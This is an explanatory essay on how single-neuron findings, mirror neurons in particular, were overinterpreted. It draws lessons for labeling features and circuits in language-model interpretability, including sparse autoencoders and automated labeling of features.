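# How single-neuron findings were overread, and what that teaches about labeling features in language models

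## Brain cells, model features and the labels put on them

Neuroscientists study the brain partly by recording from single cells while an animal or a person sees, hears or does something. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, similarly record the activity of a language model's internal components while it processes text. In both fields, researchers sometimes find a unit (a brain cell, an artificial neuron, or one of the "features" described below) with a striking pattern of activity and name it. A monkey's brain cell that fires both when the monkey grasps something and when it watches someone else grasp it became a "mirror neuron". A human cell that responds to many pictures of one person became a "concept cell". A component of a language model that is active on text about lying becomes the "deception" feature.

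A unit's name starts as shorthand for a recording, and problems arise when people later read it as an explanation. "Active on text about lying" describes the inputs that activate the unit. "The part of the model that detects deception" is a claim about what the unit does for the rest of the system, which the recording alone does not support. The two are easy to confuse because the same word is used for both. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, a page introducing a public collection of model features, describes a feature as a detector that "lights up whenever the AI recognizes a specific concept", but a pattern of activity does not establish a capacity to recognize anything.

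Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat any description of a component's role as a hypothesis until someone has tested it, and they call treating such hypotheses as conclusions "commonplace" in their field. Neuroscience had the same problem earlier. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers first offered face-selective cells as an answer to how the brain represents objects. Later work split that question into narrower ones, such as what information the cells carry and whether later stages of the brain use it.

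### Recording a brain cell

To record a cell, a neuroscientist lowers a thin electrode into the tissue until its tip is close to the cell body. Neurons signal with spikes, voltage pulses about a thousandth of a second long, and the electrode picks up spikes from whichever cells are nearby. If several are in range, software sorts the spikes by shape, with some error. The researcher presents a stimulus, counts the spikes over the next second or so, and repeats the measurement because the same picture rarely produces the same number of spikes twice. The average counts for each stimulus make up the cell's response profile, for example 2 spikes per second for a house, 3 for a hand and 40 for a face. Selectivity is how much more strongly the cell responds to one kind of input than to others.

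Some early studies found cells with very clear response patterns. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, cite Barlow's 1953 report of cells that respond to dots on a contrasting background and Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 report of cells that respond to lines of a particular orientation and width. Results like these encouraged the idea that each sensory cell encodes one meaningful thing.

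But a profile covers only the stimuli that researchers chose to present. Showing a hundred pictures ten times each, at two seconds per showing, takes more than half an hour, and a monkey or a hospital patient will sit still for only a limited time. Researchers also have limited control over which cells end up near the electrode. Newer probes record hundreds or thousands of cells at once, still a tiny fraction of the roughly 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human brain. So "this cell responds to faces" usually means that one of the few cells within reach fired much more for faces than for the other pictures in the set. The cell might also fire for things that weren't in the set, such as clocks.

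### Neurons and features in a language model

An artificial neuron takes numbers from other units and combines them into one number. In an example from Bau Lab's teaching page *Neuron Interpretation*, a neuron receives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, multiplies them by the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, and adds the products to get 0.67. Another neuron in the example has only negative weights, so its sum is below zero, and a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, leaves it inactive. Training sets the weights. A language model processes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each neuron has one activity value per token. To get a neuron's response profile, researchers therefore run a lot of text through the model and save these values.

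Many neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a single neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages between web browsers and servers) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Brain cells can also respond this way, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. Klindt and colleagues found combinations of neurons in an image network that respond to a more coherent set of inputs than single neurons do, and the result largely held in three sets of recordings from visual areas of the brain.

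The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network with more things to represent than neurons stores each one as a pattern across many neurons, and the patterns overlap. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that this is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to represent each thing separately.

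If the meaningful units are patterns, researchers need a way to find the patterns. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that they train to rewrite the model's activity as a few active features out of many. Let $x$ be the list of activity values at one place in the model for one token. The SAE turns $x$ into a longer list of feature strengths $f(x)$, and then rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from those strengths:

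$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The $W$s are tables of weights and the $b$s are constants. In the standard version, training adjusts them to make this quantity small, averaged over a large body of text:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared error of the rebuilt activity. The right-hand term, the sum of the feature strengths times a constant $\lambda$, penalizes using many features at once. According to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), typically under 1% of features are active on a given input. Each feature is a direction in the space of the model's activity, given by a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Researchers usually fix the length of every column at 1. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking all the strengths and stretching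 the columns to compensate, without reducing the number of active features.

In a toy example of the arithmetic, a layer has two neurons and its SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). The encoder computes $f_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, $f_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2.2)$ and $f_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 2x_1)$, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is zero.

| Text | Neuron activity $x$ | Feature strengths $f(x)$ | Rebuilt activity $\hat{x}$ |
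|---|---|---|---|
| A citation | (2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Korean text | (3, 4) | (0, 4.8, 0) | (2.88, 3.84) |
| An HTTP request | (0, 2) | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 2) |

Neuron 1 is active on both citations and Korean text, and neuron 2 on both Korean text and HTTP requests, while each feature is active on only one kind of text. The rebuilt activity for the Korean text is slightly off, with a squared error of 0.04. The SAE provides a direction and a strength for each feature, but no label. Someone has to look at which texts make $f_2$ positive and name it "Korean text".

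Real SAEs are much larger. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer language model and, according to Anthropic's summary of the paper, extracted more than 4,000 features from 512 neurons. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) provided SAEs for every layer of five models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's interpretability team released them even though, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, it had made fundamental research on such tools a lower priority.

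Researchers use "feature" to mean a neuron, a direction, an element of an SAE's dictionary, or a component of a circuit, according to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026). Definitions also differ in whether they require a causal effect. Barez and colleagues reserve the term for a structure that both predicts a concept and causally affects the model's behavior concerning it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) uses it for any hidden unit of an SAE. A "deception feature" in this looser sense may never have been tested causally, but a reader who has the stricter sense in mind will assume that it has.

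### Circuits and interventions

A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers propose carry out one computation together. A well-known example is a pair of attention heads, components that move information from one token to another. The earlier head records at each token which token came before it. The later head uses those records to find what followed the current token last time, and makes the model more likely to predict it again. If "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier in a text, the two heads make "Lovelace" a more likely next word after a second "Ada". Describing a circuit involves a stronger claim than labeling a feature, because the researcher must specify what each part does and how the parts connect.

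Researchers test claims about a unit's function by changing the unit while the model runs. In ablation, they remove or silence it and see how the output changes. In steering, they raise or lower a feature's activity and see how the model's text shifts. In activation patching, they replace a unit's activity on one input with its activity on another. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of taking activity from a run on "the capital of Italy is" and inserting it into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer moves from Paris toward Rome, the patched unit carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The test can't detect information the prompts share, such as that the answer should be a city.

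### How a feature gets its label

Nobody can read examples for a million features, so researchers have language models write the labels, a method called automated interpretation. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced the approach in 2023, using GPT-4 to label each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older model. Paulo and colleagues built an open-source version for SAE features.

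They first ran about ten million tokens of mostly web text through a model and its SAE and recorded everywhere each feature was active. For each feature, they then gave another model (Llama 3.1 70B) 40 excerpts of 32 tokens that activated it, with the active tokens emphasized and their activation strengths listed, and asked for a short description of the common pattern. One feature's excerpts contained phrases about returning, circling back and being forced to retreat, and the model's label described words of directional movement, often a return or reversal.

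Next, a model receives the label and a fresh mix of excerpts, and has to sort those that activate the feature from those that do not. The better it sorts them, the higher the label's score. Writing labels this way costs about $200 per million features. OpenAI's original method was more expensive because GPT-4 used the label to predict how strongly the neuron activated at every token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real values.

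A high score means that the label predicts when the unit is active on text similar to the sample. OpenAI acknowledged that this reveals little about the unit's function. It gave the example of a neuron that is active on periods, which could be signaling that the next word needs a capital letter or could be counting sentences. The label "periods" would score equally well in both cases. Paulo and colleagues found a feature with the opposite problem, where raising its activation makes the model produce words about reputation, but no simple description covers the inputs that activate it.

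Most of OpenAI's labels also scored poorly as predictions, and only a little over 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8. Methods have since improved. In the pipeline from *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), a model writes test cases for its own label, including negative and adversarial ones. It then revises the label for up to three rounds by default, stopping early if it reaches 80% accuracy and 85% confidence. Kim and colleagues object that in all such systems a language model still makes the final judgment, and that there is no answer key to check that judgment against.

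### Access to models and access to brains

Model researchers have far better access to their subject than neuroscientists do. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, makes this case, and most of it holds up. A model researcher can record every neuron on as many inputs as she wants, without recording noise or an animal that tires, and return to the same neurons the next day. She knows the strength of every connection, while neuroscientists are still mapping which cells connect. She can silence or edit any unit precisely. She can also start from random noise and construct an input that strongly activates a chosen neuron, which helps separate what the neuron responds to from what merely tends to accompany it. A colleague elsewhere can study the same neuron, whereas a neuroscientist who reports an interesting cell soon loses access to it because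 probes come out, patients go home and cells change.

Olah repeated the argument in a keynote to neuroscientists in 2026. The talk got a cool reception, but a neuroscientist in the audience agreed in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026) that language models are easier to study than brains. Her reservation was that many people in the room wanted to understand animals and brains in particular.

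One item on Olah's list applies less well to language models. He noted that image networks reuse the same weights across the picture, which left only about 1,000 distinct neurons in the early layers of one famous network, few enough to study one by one. Language models reuse weights across token positions too, but they still have hundreds of thousands or millions of distinct units.

A larger difference is that Olah was writing about neurons, while most labels now in use are for SAE features. Neurons are part of the model itself, whereas features come from a fitting procedure, and Hu and colleagues stress that the resulting set is only one of the possible ways to divide up the model's activity. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on general text mostly lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts for the same kind of model have one.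 Another lab can check a feature exactly only by using the same SAE. The fit also loses information. When researchers replaced part of GPT-4's activity with the version rebuilt by an SAE with 16 million features, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Each feature label also gets less attention than a neuron label does. A neuroscientist may spend months on a few dozen cells, while labeling a feature costs a fiftieth of a cent at Paulo and colleagues' prices. Ablating or steering a single feature is also cheap, and far easier than anything comparable in a brain, but someone has to choose which features to test. According to Kim and colleagues, an SAE typically has 16,384 to 262,144 features, and people inspect around a hundred by hand in a typical study.

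## Mirror neurons: how a recording became a theory of understanding

Before they discovered mirror neurons, Giacomo Rizzolatti and his group at the University of Parma spent years recording from area F5 of the macaque monkey's premotor cortex, which is involved in planning movements. Most cells there fire when the monkey performs an action with its hand or mouth, such as grasping, holding or tearing, and some fire only for one type of grip. By 1988 the group was describing F5 as a "motor vocabulary", a stock of actions the monkey can draw on.

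Some F5 cells also responded when the monkey wasn't moving. *Eight Problems for the Mirror Neuron Theory of Action Understanding* (Hickok, 2009), a critical review by a cognitive scientist, reports that about 40% responded to touch and about 17% to things the monkey saw. The Parma group thought these responses let the senses call up a suitable action, so that seeing a raisin readies the grip for picking it up. They did not conclude that the cells enable a monkey to recognize raisins. As late as 2005, Rizzolatti and colleagues wrote that F5 cells responding to objects seem to have no role in identifying them.

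### The recordings

In the summer of 1991, Rizzolatti's colleague Vittorio Gallese was picking up objects to show a monkey before an experiment, according to Quanta Magazine's *Overexposure Distorted the Science of Mirror Neurons*. Cells that fired when the monkey grasped these objects also fired when Gallese grasped them.

Di Pellegrino, Fadiga and colleagues (1992) published the first report of mirror neurons, *Understanding motor events*. They wrote that many F5 cells become active when a monkey watches an experimenter put food on a table, take it from another person's hand or manipulate an object. They always found a clear link between the movement a cell responded to when the monkey watched and the one it responded to when the monkey moved. The paper already used the language of understanding, both in its title and in its conclusion that these cells can retrieve movements on the basis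 of "the meaning of the observed actions".

Four years later, *Action recognition in the premotor cortex* (Gallese, Fadiga and colleagues, 1996) gave a detailed report on 532 F5 cells recorded in two monkeys. Of these, 92 (17%) responded to both performed and observed actions, and the group named them mirror neurons. One such cell was silent when an experimenter showed the monkey a raisin on a tray. It started firing as the experimenter's hand formed a grip and stopped once the hand left the raisin. The cell stayed silent while the tray moved toward the monkey, then fired again when the monkey took the raisin. It fired only weakly when the experimenter used pliers.

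Of the 92 cells, 51 (55%) responded to the sight of only one type of action, most often grasping. Food and other objects on their own did not activate them, nor did faces, body movements or emotional gestures such as threats. Miming a grasp without an object had little or no effect. Miming the right action with a suitable object in view had no effect either if the hand wasn't directed at the object.

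The name "mirror" suggests a closer match than most of the cells showed. In 29 of the 92 cells (about 32%), the seen and performed actions matched in both type and manner. For example, both might be a grasp between thumb and index finger. Gallese and colleagues called these cells strictly congruent. Another 56 (61%) were broadly congruent: the two actions were related but not the same. Most of these fired when the monkey performed one particular action and when it saw any of two or more actions. The remaining seven showed no clear relationship.

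Gallese and colleagues checked whether the monkeys were making small movements of their own while they watched, which could have explained the firing. In separate sessions they measured the electrical activity of three hand muscles and one mouth muscle, and found none while the monkey was watching. They also recorded 49 cells in the hand region of the primary motor cortex, which controls movement more directly than F5 does, and none fired during observation. To test whether cells fired during the monkey's own grasp only because it could see its hand, they recorded 14 cells in the dark, and all 14 still fired.

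They also considered whether the monkey was preparing to copy the action. But the monkeys didn't copy it, and the cells stopped firing just as the food came within reach, when preparation should have been strongest. Together these checks make a good case that the cells respond when the monkey sees certain actions, as well as when it acts.

### What "understanding" meant

In their results, Gallese and colleagues wrote that terms such as "grasping neurons" were descriptive and "neutral as far as their function is concerned". But in the discussion they proposed functions for the neurons, including learning by imitation and "understanding". By "understanding" they meant the capacity to recognize that someone is performing an action, tell it apart from similar actions, and use this information to act appropriately. They added that this capacity need not involve self-consciousness.

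They reason that a monkey grasping something can predict what will happen, because it has learned which results follow from which motor activity. If seeing someone else grasp produces the same activity, the monkey can apply that knowledge to the other individual. They conclude that the meaning of the action "should be recognized, because of the similarity between the two representations". This requires some other part of the brain to use the F5 activity in this way, which the recordings did not cover.

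The paper also contains a rival idea. Cells in another region, the superior temporal sulcus, respond to the sight of hand actions much as mirror neurons do, but they are not active during movement. Gallese and colleagues allowed that this region might hold the meaning of seen actions while F5 holds a version for use in movement. They thought it equally possible that the two regions were stages of one analysis, and left the question open.

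The group and its associates soon wrote less cautiously. A companion paper, *Premotor cortex and the recognition of motor actions* (Rizzolatti, Fadiga and colleagues, 1996), proposed that the motor representation is "at the basis of the understanding of motor events". Hickok collects the later definitions. In 2001 Rizzolatti, Leonardo Fogassi and Gallese defined action understanding as achieving an "internal description" of an action and using it to organize future behavior. They also made the causal claim explicit, writing that people understand an action "because the motor representation of that action is activated in our brain". In 2004 Rizzolatti and Laila Craighero wrote that the mirror system "transforms visual information into knowledge".

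By 2005, Rizzolatti and colleagues had raised the standard for understanding. They held that a purely visual representation describes the visible movement but misses what the action is about, what its goal is and how it relates to other actions. A monkey that could tell grasping from placing by sight, and respond suitably, would have understood the action under the 1996 definition but might not have under the 2005 one. Hickok thinks one idea stayed constant through these changes, namely that an individual's own actions carry meaning, and seeing the same actions in others gives access to that meaning.

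The theory also came to rely on different cells. Steinhorst and Funke (2014), in *Mirror neuron activity is no proof for action understanding*, point out that the early theory needed the seen and performed actions to be the same, which fits only the strictly congruent cells. By 2010 Rizzolatti and the philosopher Corrado Sinigaglia were writing about a match between goals, which fits the broadly congruent majority. But people also understand actions they don't perform, such as barking, and brain scans show no activity in the mirror areas when they watch a dog bark. Rizzolatti and Sinigaglia dealt with such cases by separating the visual labeling of an action from "understanding from the inside" and counting only the second as "a real understanding". Steinhorst and Funke object that this ties real understanding to mirror neurons by definition, so no experiment could separate them.

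### Three experiments offered as support

If mirror neurons support understanding, their activity should depend on what the action is, regardless of what the monkey sees. Three experiments by the Parma group seemed to show this.

Umiltà, Kohler and colleagues (2001), in *I Know What You Are Doing*, used the fact that mirror neurons hardly respond to mimed grasps. They compared four conditions: a real grasp in full view, a mimed grasp in full view, and the same two actions with the final part hidden behind a screen. Before the hidden real grasp, the monkey saw that there was an object behind the screen, then watched the experimenter's hand disappear behind the screen. The visible part of the mimed reach was much the same, but there was no object to grasp.

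More than half of the mirror neurons they tested fired during the hidden grasp. One cell that they illustrated in detail fired for the real grasp with or without the screen, and barely at all for either mimed one. What the monkey could see during the reach does not explain the difference, so the cell's activity must have depended on what the monkey knew about the object. In their abstract Umiltà and colleagues drew a fairly cautious conclusion, that mirror neuron activity "could be at the basis of action recognition". (A memory of the object could also produce this result without any grasp of the action's meaning.)

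A year later the group tested responses to sound. In *Hearing Sounds, Understanding Actions* (2002), Kohler, Keysers and colleagues recorded 497 F5 cells in three monkeys and found that 63 (13%) fired both when the monkey performed a hand action and when it heard the sound of that action. The sound of a peanut breaking was the most effective for 27 of these cells, and the sound of paper ripping for 21. To check that the cells weren't responding to any startling noise, the group tested 32 of them with loud noises, animal calls and similar sounds. Five responded weakly and the rest showed no significant response.

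They then tested 33 cells more strictly, using two actions per cell in random order. The monkey saw each action, heard it, saw and heard it together, or performed it. Of the 33 cells, 29 distinguished between the two actions by sound, and 22 of those also distinguished them by sight, responding more strongly to the same action. One cell fired when the monkey broke a peanut, watched someone break one, or only heard the shell crack, but it responded weakly to grasping a ring. Since the sight and sound of a breaking peanut have no visual features in common, Kohler and colleagues concluded that such cells represent "the meaning of actions". However, a learned association between the sound and the movement would predict the same responses. Another peanut-breaking cell responded to the sound alone but not to the silent sight, so sight and sound were not interchangeable for every cell.

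The third experiment, by Fogassi and colleagues in 2005, was about intentions. As Hickok describes it, they recorded in the inferior parietal lobule, an area further back in the brain that also contains mirror neurons. Monkeys learned to grasp food and eat it, or to grasp an object and put it in a container. In some trials the container was right next to the monkey's mouth, so the two movements were nearly the same. In others the monkey put food in the container, which controlled for the difference between handling food and an object.

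Some cells fired more during grasps that led to eating and others during grasps that led to placing, and some kept the same preference when the monkey watched an experimenter. The difference appeared during the grasp, before the action was complete, so it seemed to reflect the purpose of the movement. Fogassi and colleagues concluded that the cells allow a monkey to predict the goal of another individual's action and so to "read" that individual's intention. This result is the hardest of the three to explain as a simple sensory response, though a cell that fires differently depending on the coming action could also be preparing the monkey's own mouth for food. Five years later, Simone, Ferrari and Fogassi, writing with other Parma colleagues, treated the conclusion as settled, introducing a new study with the statement that earlier work had "shown" the area to play a role in understanding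 intentions.

None of the three experiments tested whether the monkeys understood what they saw or heard, for instance by having them choose a response that depended on the action. In each case the researchers inferred understanding from the pattern of firing.

### From monkeys to people

Researchers also extended the claim from monkeys to people, beginning with the 1996 paper itself. Gallese and colleagues offered several kinds of evidence that people have a similar system. In one experiment, researchers applied magnetic pulses to people's motor cortex and measured the resulting muscle responses. The responses grew when people watched someone grasp an object, but only in the muscles they would use to make the same movement. Brain scans that measure blood flow showed activity in Broca's area, which is associated with speech production and is probably the human counterpart of F5, while people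 watched grasping. Patients with language loss after brain damage also often have trouble recognizing pantomimes.

This evidence was indirect, and parts of it matched the monkey results poorly. The monkeys' motor cortex cells and muscles were inactive during observation, whereas results from the magnetic pulse experiments suggested that observation had some effect on the human motor system. Gallese and colleagues proposed that the human activity was too weak to make motor cortex cells fire. Pantomimes were also an odd choice of evidence, because the monkeys' mirror neurons barely responded to them.

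When researchers moved from studying monkeys to studying people, they also moved from recording single cells to scanning whole brain areas. A scanner averages over very large numbers of cells, so an area can be active during both watching and doing even if different cells are responsible for each. By 2005 researchers were nevertheless calling parts of the human brain "mirror neuron areas" and interpreting stronger activity there as the coding of other people's intentions. Researchers did not directly record human cells with mirror responses until 2010, in patients undergoing neurosurgery.

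In 1996, Gallese and colleagues extended the idea to speech. They wrote that "one is tempted to speculate" that cells in Broca's area match the speech movements a person hears with the ones she makes, and that these cells are the basis of speech perception. They had not recorded any such cells. The idea came from an older theory that people perceive speech by working out the speaker's mouth movements. In the companion paper, Rizzolatti and colleagues suggested that human verbal communication had developed from an older system for recognizing gestures. In 2002, Kohler and colleagues argued that cells that respond to the sound of actions might help explain how spoken language evolved.

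In 1996 the Parma group suggested imitation as one function of mirror neurons, but adult macaques don't imitate. Rizzolatti and Craighero accepted in 2004 that imitation could not be the neurons' primary function and limited the claim to humans. That left the claim without direct support from the monkey recordings.

In 1998 Gallese and the philosopher Alvin Goldman extended the theory to mind-reading, the ability to work out what others want, believe or intend. *What Scientists Learned Amid the Fluctuating Fad in Mirror Neurons Research* (Shepherd, 2022) summarizes their proposal: seeing an action sets off a simulation of it in the observer's brain, which recalls the observer's own intentions when doing the same thing, and the observer attributes those intentions to the other person. The subject matter later widened to include reason and language in 2005 and social cognition in 2007, judging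 by the titles listed on the page *Vittorio Gallese*. The 1998 paper has nearly 5,000 citations, compared with about 7,400 for the 1996 recordings.

The discoverers themselves proposed much of what critics later called hype, though often hedged with words like "possible" and "speculate". People outside the group made the broadest claims. In a 2000 essay for the website Edge, the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran predicted that mirror neurons would do for psychology what DNA did for biology. Quanta Magazine dates the main spread of such claims to 2002–2009, when popular writers and scientists from many fields used mirror neurons to explain empathy, altruism, learning and autism. On January 10, 2006, the New York Times ran an article headlined "Cells That Read Minds".

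Some researchers argued that if mirror neurons let people understand others, faulty ones might explain why autistic people find social interaction difficult. Researchers other than Rizzolatti did much to promote this "broken mirror" hypothesis, but he also co-wrote a 2007 paper on a related idea, that autistic children have trouble linking single movements into whole actions. The claim that mirror neurons explain empathy has a similarly mixed origin. The 2008 German edition of Rizzolatti and Sinigaglia's book on mirror neurons had a subtitle that translates as "the biological basis of compassion".

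The theory also changed how scientists read results that had nothing to do with it. In the early 2000s Hickok found that motor areas for speech become active when people listen to speech, which he considered unsurprising. Other researchers took it as evidence of mirror neurons, and he began opening his talks by saying that his work wasn't about them. The annual number of papers with "mirror neuron" in the title peaked at more than 300 in 2013 and had fallen below 150 by 2020.

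## Mirror neurons: the tests, the replies and what is left

In his 2009 review, Hickok suggested treating mirror neurons the way the Parma group already treated the F5 cells that respond to graspable objects, unless evidence ruled this out. On this null hypothesis, F5 links sensations to movements, and a cell that fires at the sight of grasping is another such link. Anyone claiming that mirror neurons are the basis of understanding would then have to show that they do something a learned link couldn't.

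Such links can form without understanding. If a puff of air to the eye repeatedly follows a tone, a person soon blinks at the tone alone, and nobody takes the blink to represent the tone's meaning.

### What the supporting experiments left out

Hickok thought learned associations could explain all three of the Parma group's supporting experiments. In his view, an association between sound and action was enough to explain the responses to sounds, and the monkey's memory of the object was enough to explain the responses to hidden grasps. If memory uses the same brain systems as sight, F5 receives much the same input when the object is hidden as when it is visible.

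The parietal cells that distinguished grasping to eat from grasping to place were harder to explain. Hickok supposed that the brain works out the goal somewhere outside the motor system. A monkey about to eat opens its mouth and salivates, while a monkey about to place an object might anticipate the feel of the container or the sound of the object dropping in. Cells receiving signals from these preparations would fire differently during the two grasps, and watching someone else could trigger the same preparations by association. This is possible, but Hickok had no direct evidence for it.

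Hickok also objected that nobody in these experiments had measured understanding, although Rizzolatti and Craighero had written in 2004 that mirror neuron activity "correlates with action understanding". This objection doesn't depend on a rival explanation. Steinhorst and Funke call the inference from firing to understanding circular, because if firing counts as proof of understanding, no recording could ever show a mirror neuron firing without understanding.

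Researchers can measure understanding in monkeys, at least in the modest sense that Gallese and colleagues defined in 1996. Steinhorst and Funke cite a 2007 study of rhesus monkeys, which can't throw but still respond correctly when they see a person throwing. This is the kind of behavior the 1996 definition requires.

### Mirror responses in the primary motor cortex

One of the original controls also failed. Gallese and colleagues had seen no response in the primary motor cortex during observation, and used this as evidence that mirror neurons weren't just producing movement commands that stopped short of the muscles. In 2007, Tkach, Reimer and Hatsopoulos found cells in the primary motor cortex that responded during observation. They suggested that their monkeys were covertly generating a motor command, and that the same cells fired during both action and observation because the visual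 goal was the same.

Those monkeys were watching a cursor move to targets, which is rather different from watching a hand. In *M1 Corticospinal Mirror Neurons and Their Role in Movement Suppression during Action Observation* (2013), Vigneswaran, Philipp and colleagues had monkeys watch an experimenter pick up food between finger and thumb. They recorded 132 cells that send signals from the primary motor cortex to the spinal cord, and 65 (49%) showed mirror-like activity. Of these, 38 fired more during observation, while others fired less. Vigneswaran and colleagues thought the differences between activity during watching and during movement might help explain why we don't imitate every action we see.

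In *Movement initiation and grasp representation in premotor and primary motor cortex*, Jerjian and colleagues later compared watching with withholding a movement. The overall pattern of activity in the monkeys' primary motor cortex was much more similar between these two conditions than between watching and grasping, so some of the activity during watching may help keep the monkey still. The original muscle recordings are still evidence that the monkeys weren't moving, but researchers can no longer assume that the lower levels of the motor system are inactive during observation.

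### Retraining the mirror response

If mirror responses come from learned links, new learning should be able to change them. Catmur, Walsh and Heyes tested this in people in *Sensorimotor Learning Configures the Human Mirror System* (2007). They applied single magnetic pulses to the motor cortex and measured the response of two hand muscles, one that moves the index finger outward and one that moves the little finger outward. Before training, each muscle responded more strongly when the person watched the finger it moves.

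Catmur and colleagues screened 44 people and chose the 16 who showed this effect most clearly. They randomly assigned eight to move the same finger they saw moving on a screen, and eight to move the other one. Each person did 864 training trials. Those who had to move the other finger took about 450 milliseconds to respond, compared with 275 for those who moved the same finger, though they sped up with practice.

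A day later, everyone watched the finger movements again without responding. In the group that had practiced the opposite movements, the effect had reversed, so the index-finger muscle now responded more to the sight of a little finger moving, and the little-finger muscle responded more to a moving index finger. The matching group hadn't changed. Both groups had seen and performed the two movements equally often, so the difference must have come from how the training paired them. Choosing people with unusually strong effects could make the effects look smaller on a second test, but it wouldn't reverse them in only one group.

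Other researchers then tested whether the reversed response appears later than the normal one, which might mean that a slower process was masking an intact mirror response. *Timecourse of mirror and counter-mirror effects measured with transcranial magnetic stimulation* found the reversal at every time point where it had found a normal mirror effect, starting about 200 milliseconds after the observed movement began.

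Hickok used the training study as evidence against the theory. He wrote that the trained people "presumably" did not mistake one finger for the other, so their motor response had changed without changing their understanding. But Press, Heyes and Kilner (2010) pointed out in *Learning to understand others' actions* that nobody had checked this. Hickok criticized the Parma group for the same kind of untested assumption about understanding. His assumption is plausible for a movement as obvious as a raised finger, but the training might still have affected quicker or more difficult judgments.

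### Patients who can perform but not recognize, or the reverse

If people understand actions through their own motor representations, a person who loses the ability to perform an action should also have trouble recognizing it. Several teams tested this in patients with brain damage, many of whom had limb apraxia, which is difficulty performing skilled actions that isn't explained by muscle weakness. Hickok reviewed three of these studies, by Negri and colleagues (2007), Tessari and colleagues (2007), and Pazzaglia, Smania and colleagues (2008, *Neural underpinnings of gesture discrimination in patients with limb apraxia*).

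| Study | Patients | Correlation between performing and recognizing | Individual patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negri and colleagues | 37, with damage on one side of the brain | 0.58 | Some could use objects but not recognize mimed actions, and others the reverse |
| Tessari and colleagues | 22, with left-side damage | −0.13 | One scored 100% on object use and 20% on recognition; another 57% and 100% |
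| Pazzaglia and colleagues | 21, with limb apraxia | About 0.5 | 14 had a severe recognition deficit and 7 had none |

The group correlations are weak evidence because brain damage often covers a large area, so a patient can lose two unrelated abilities that rely on neighboring tissue. Individual patients are more informative, especially when some have lost only one ability and others only the other, as in the studies by Negri and Tessari. Hickok took these cases to show that recognizing actions doesn't depend on being able to perform them.

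Defenders of the theory have ways to explain these cases, though. A patient who recognizes actions but can't perform them might have damage somewhere between the mirror neurons and the muscles. A patient who performs actions but can't recognize them might have damage in the visual areas that send information to the mirror neurons. Whether such a case counts against the theory therefore depends on where the damage is.

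Pazzaglia and colleagues found that their patients' difficulty in judging whether someone had performed a gesture correctly was associated with damage to the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area and belongs to the proposed human mirror system. They concluded that the damage caused the difficulty. Hickok examined the individual results and was unconvinced. Among the patients with a recognition deficit, the amount of damage to this area didn't predict how badly they did, and the four with the most damage scored about the same as the three with the least. He also noted that the analysis used the percentage of correct answers, without correcting for a patient's general tendency to answer yes or no.

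The patient evidence is therefore hard to reconcile with the strong claim that performing and recognizing actions are the same ability, but the motor system could still help with recognition. Raffaella Rumiati, who worked on the Tessari study, and her colleagues (2010) similarly argue that the observations fit neither complete separation nor total overlap between producing and recognizing actions.

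The evidence on speech is clearer. People with Broca's aphasia often have extensive damage to the left frontal lobe and speak with great difficulty. In one study that Hickok cites, nine such patients did as well on a 236-item test of understanding spoken words as people without brain damage.

Some patients with speech production problems struggle to judge whether two syllables, such as "ba" and "da", are the same, and supporters of motor theories cited this as evidence for those theories. But a 1980 study found 19 patients who were impaired on the syllable task and still matched spoken words to pictures perfectly, while another nine had the reverse problem. Hickok suggests that comparing syllables requires something that ordinary listening doesn't, such as working memory.

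### The defenders' replies and the stimulation studies

Disabling mirror neurons would be a more direct test than looking for patients with suitable damage. Rizzolatti and Craighero argued that this isn't feasible in monkeys, because mirror neurons are on both sides of the brain and in parietal cortex as well as F5, and because other mechanisms can also recognize actions. Damaging the whole system, they said, would cause such general problems that the results would be hard to interpret.

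Hickok replied that researchers had already disrupted F5 enough to impair grasping. If understanding depends on the same motor representations, it should suffer too, even if other areas contain more mirror neurons. Nobody had reported such an effect. He also thought that accepting other mechanisms created a new problem for the theory. If another area can recognize an action, it could send the result to F5, and mirror neurons would respond only after the action had been recognized.

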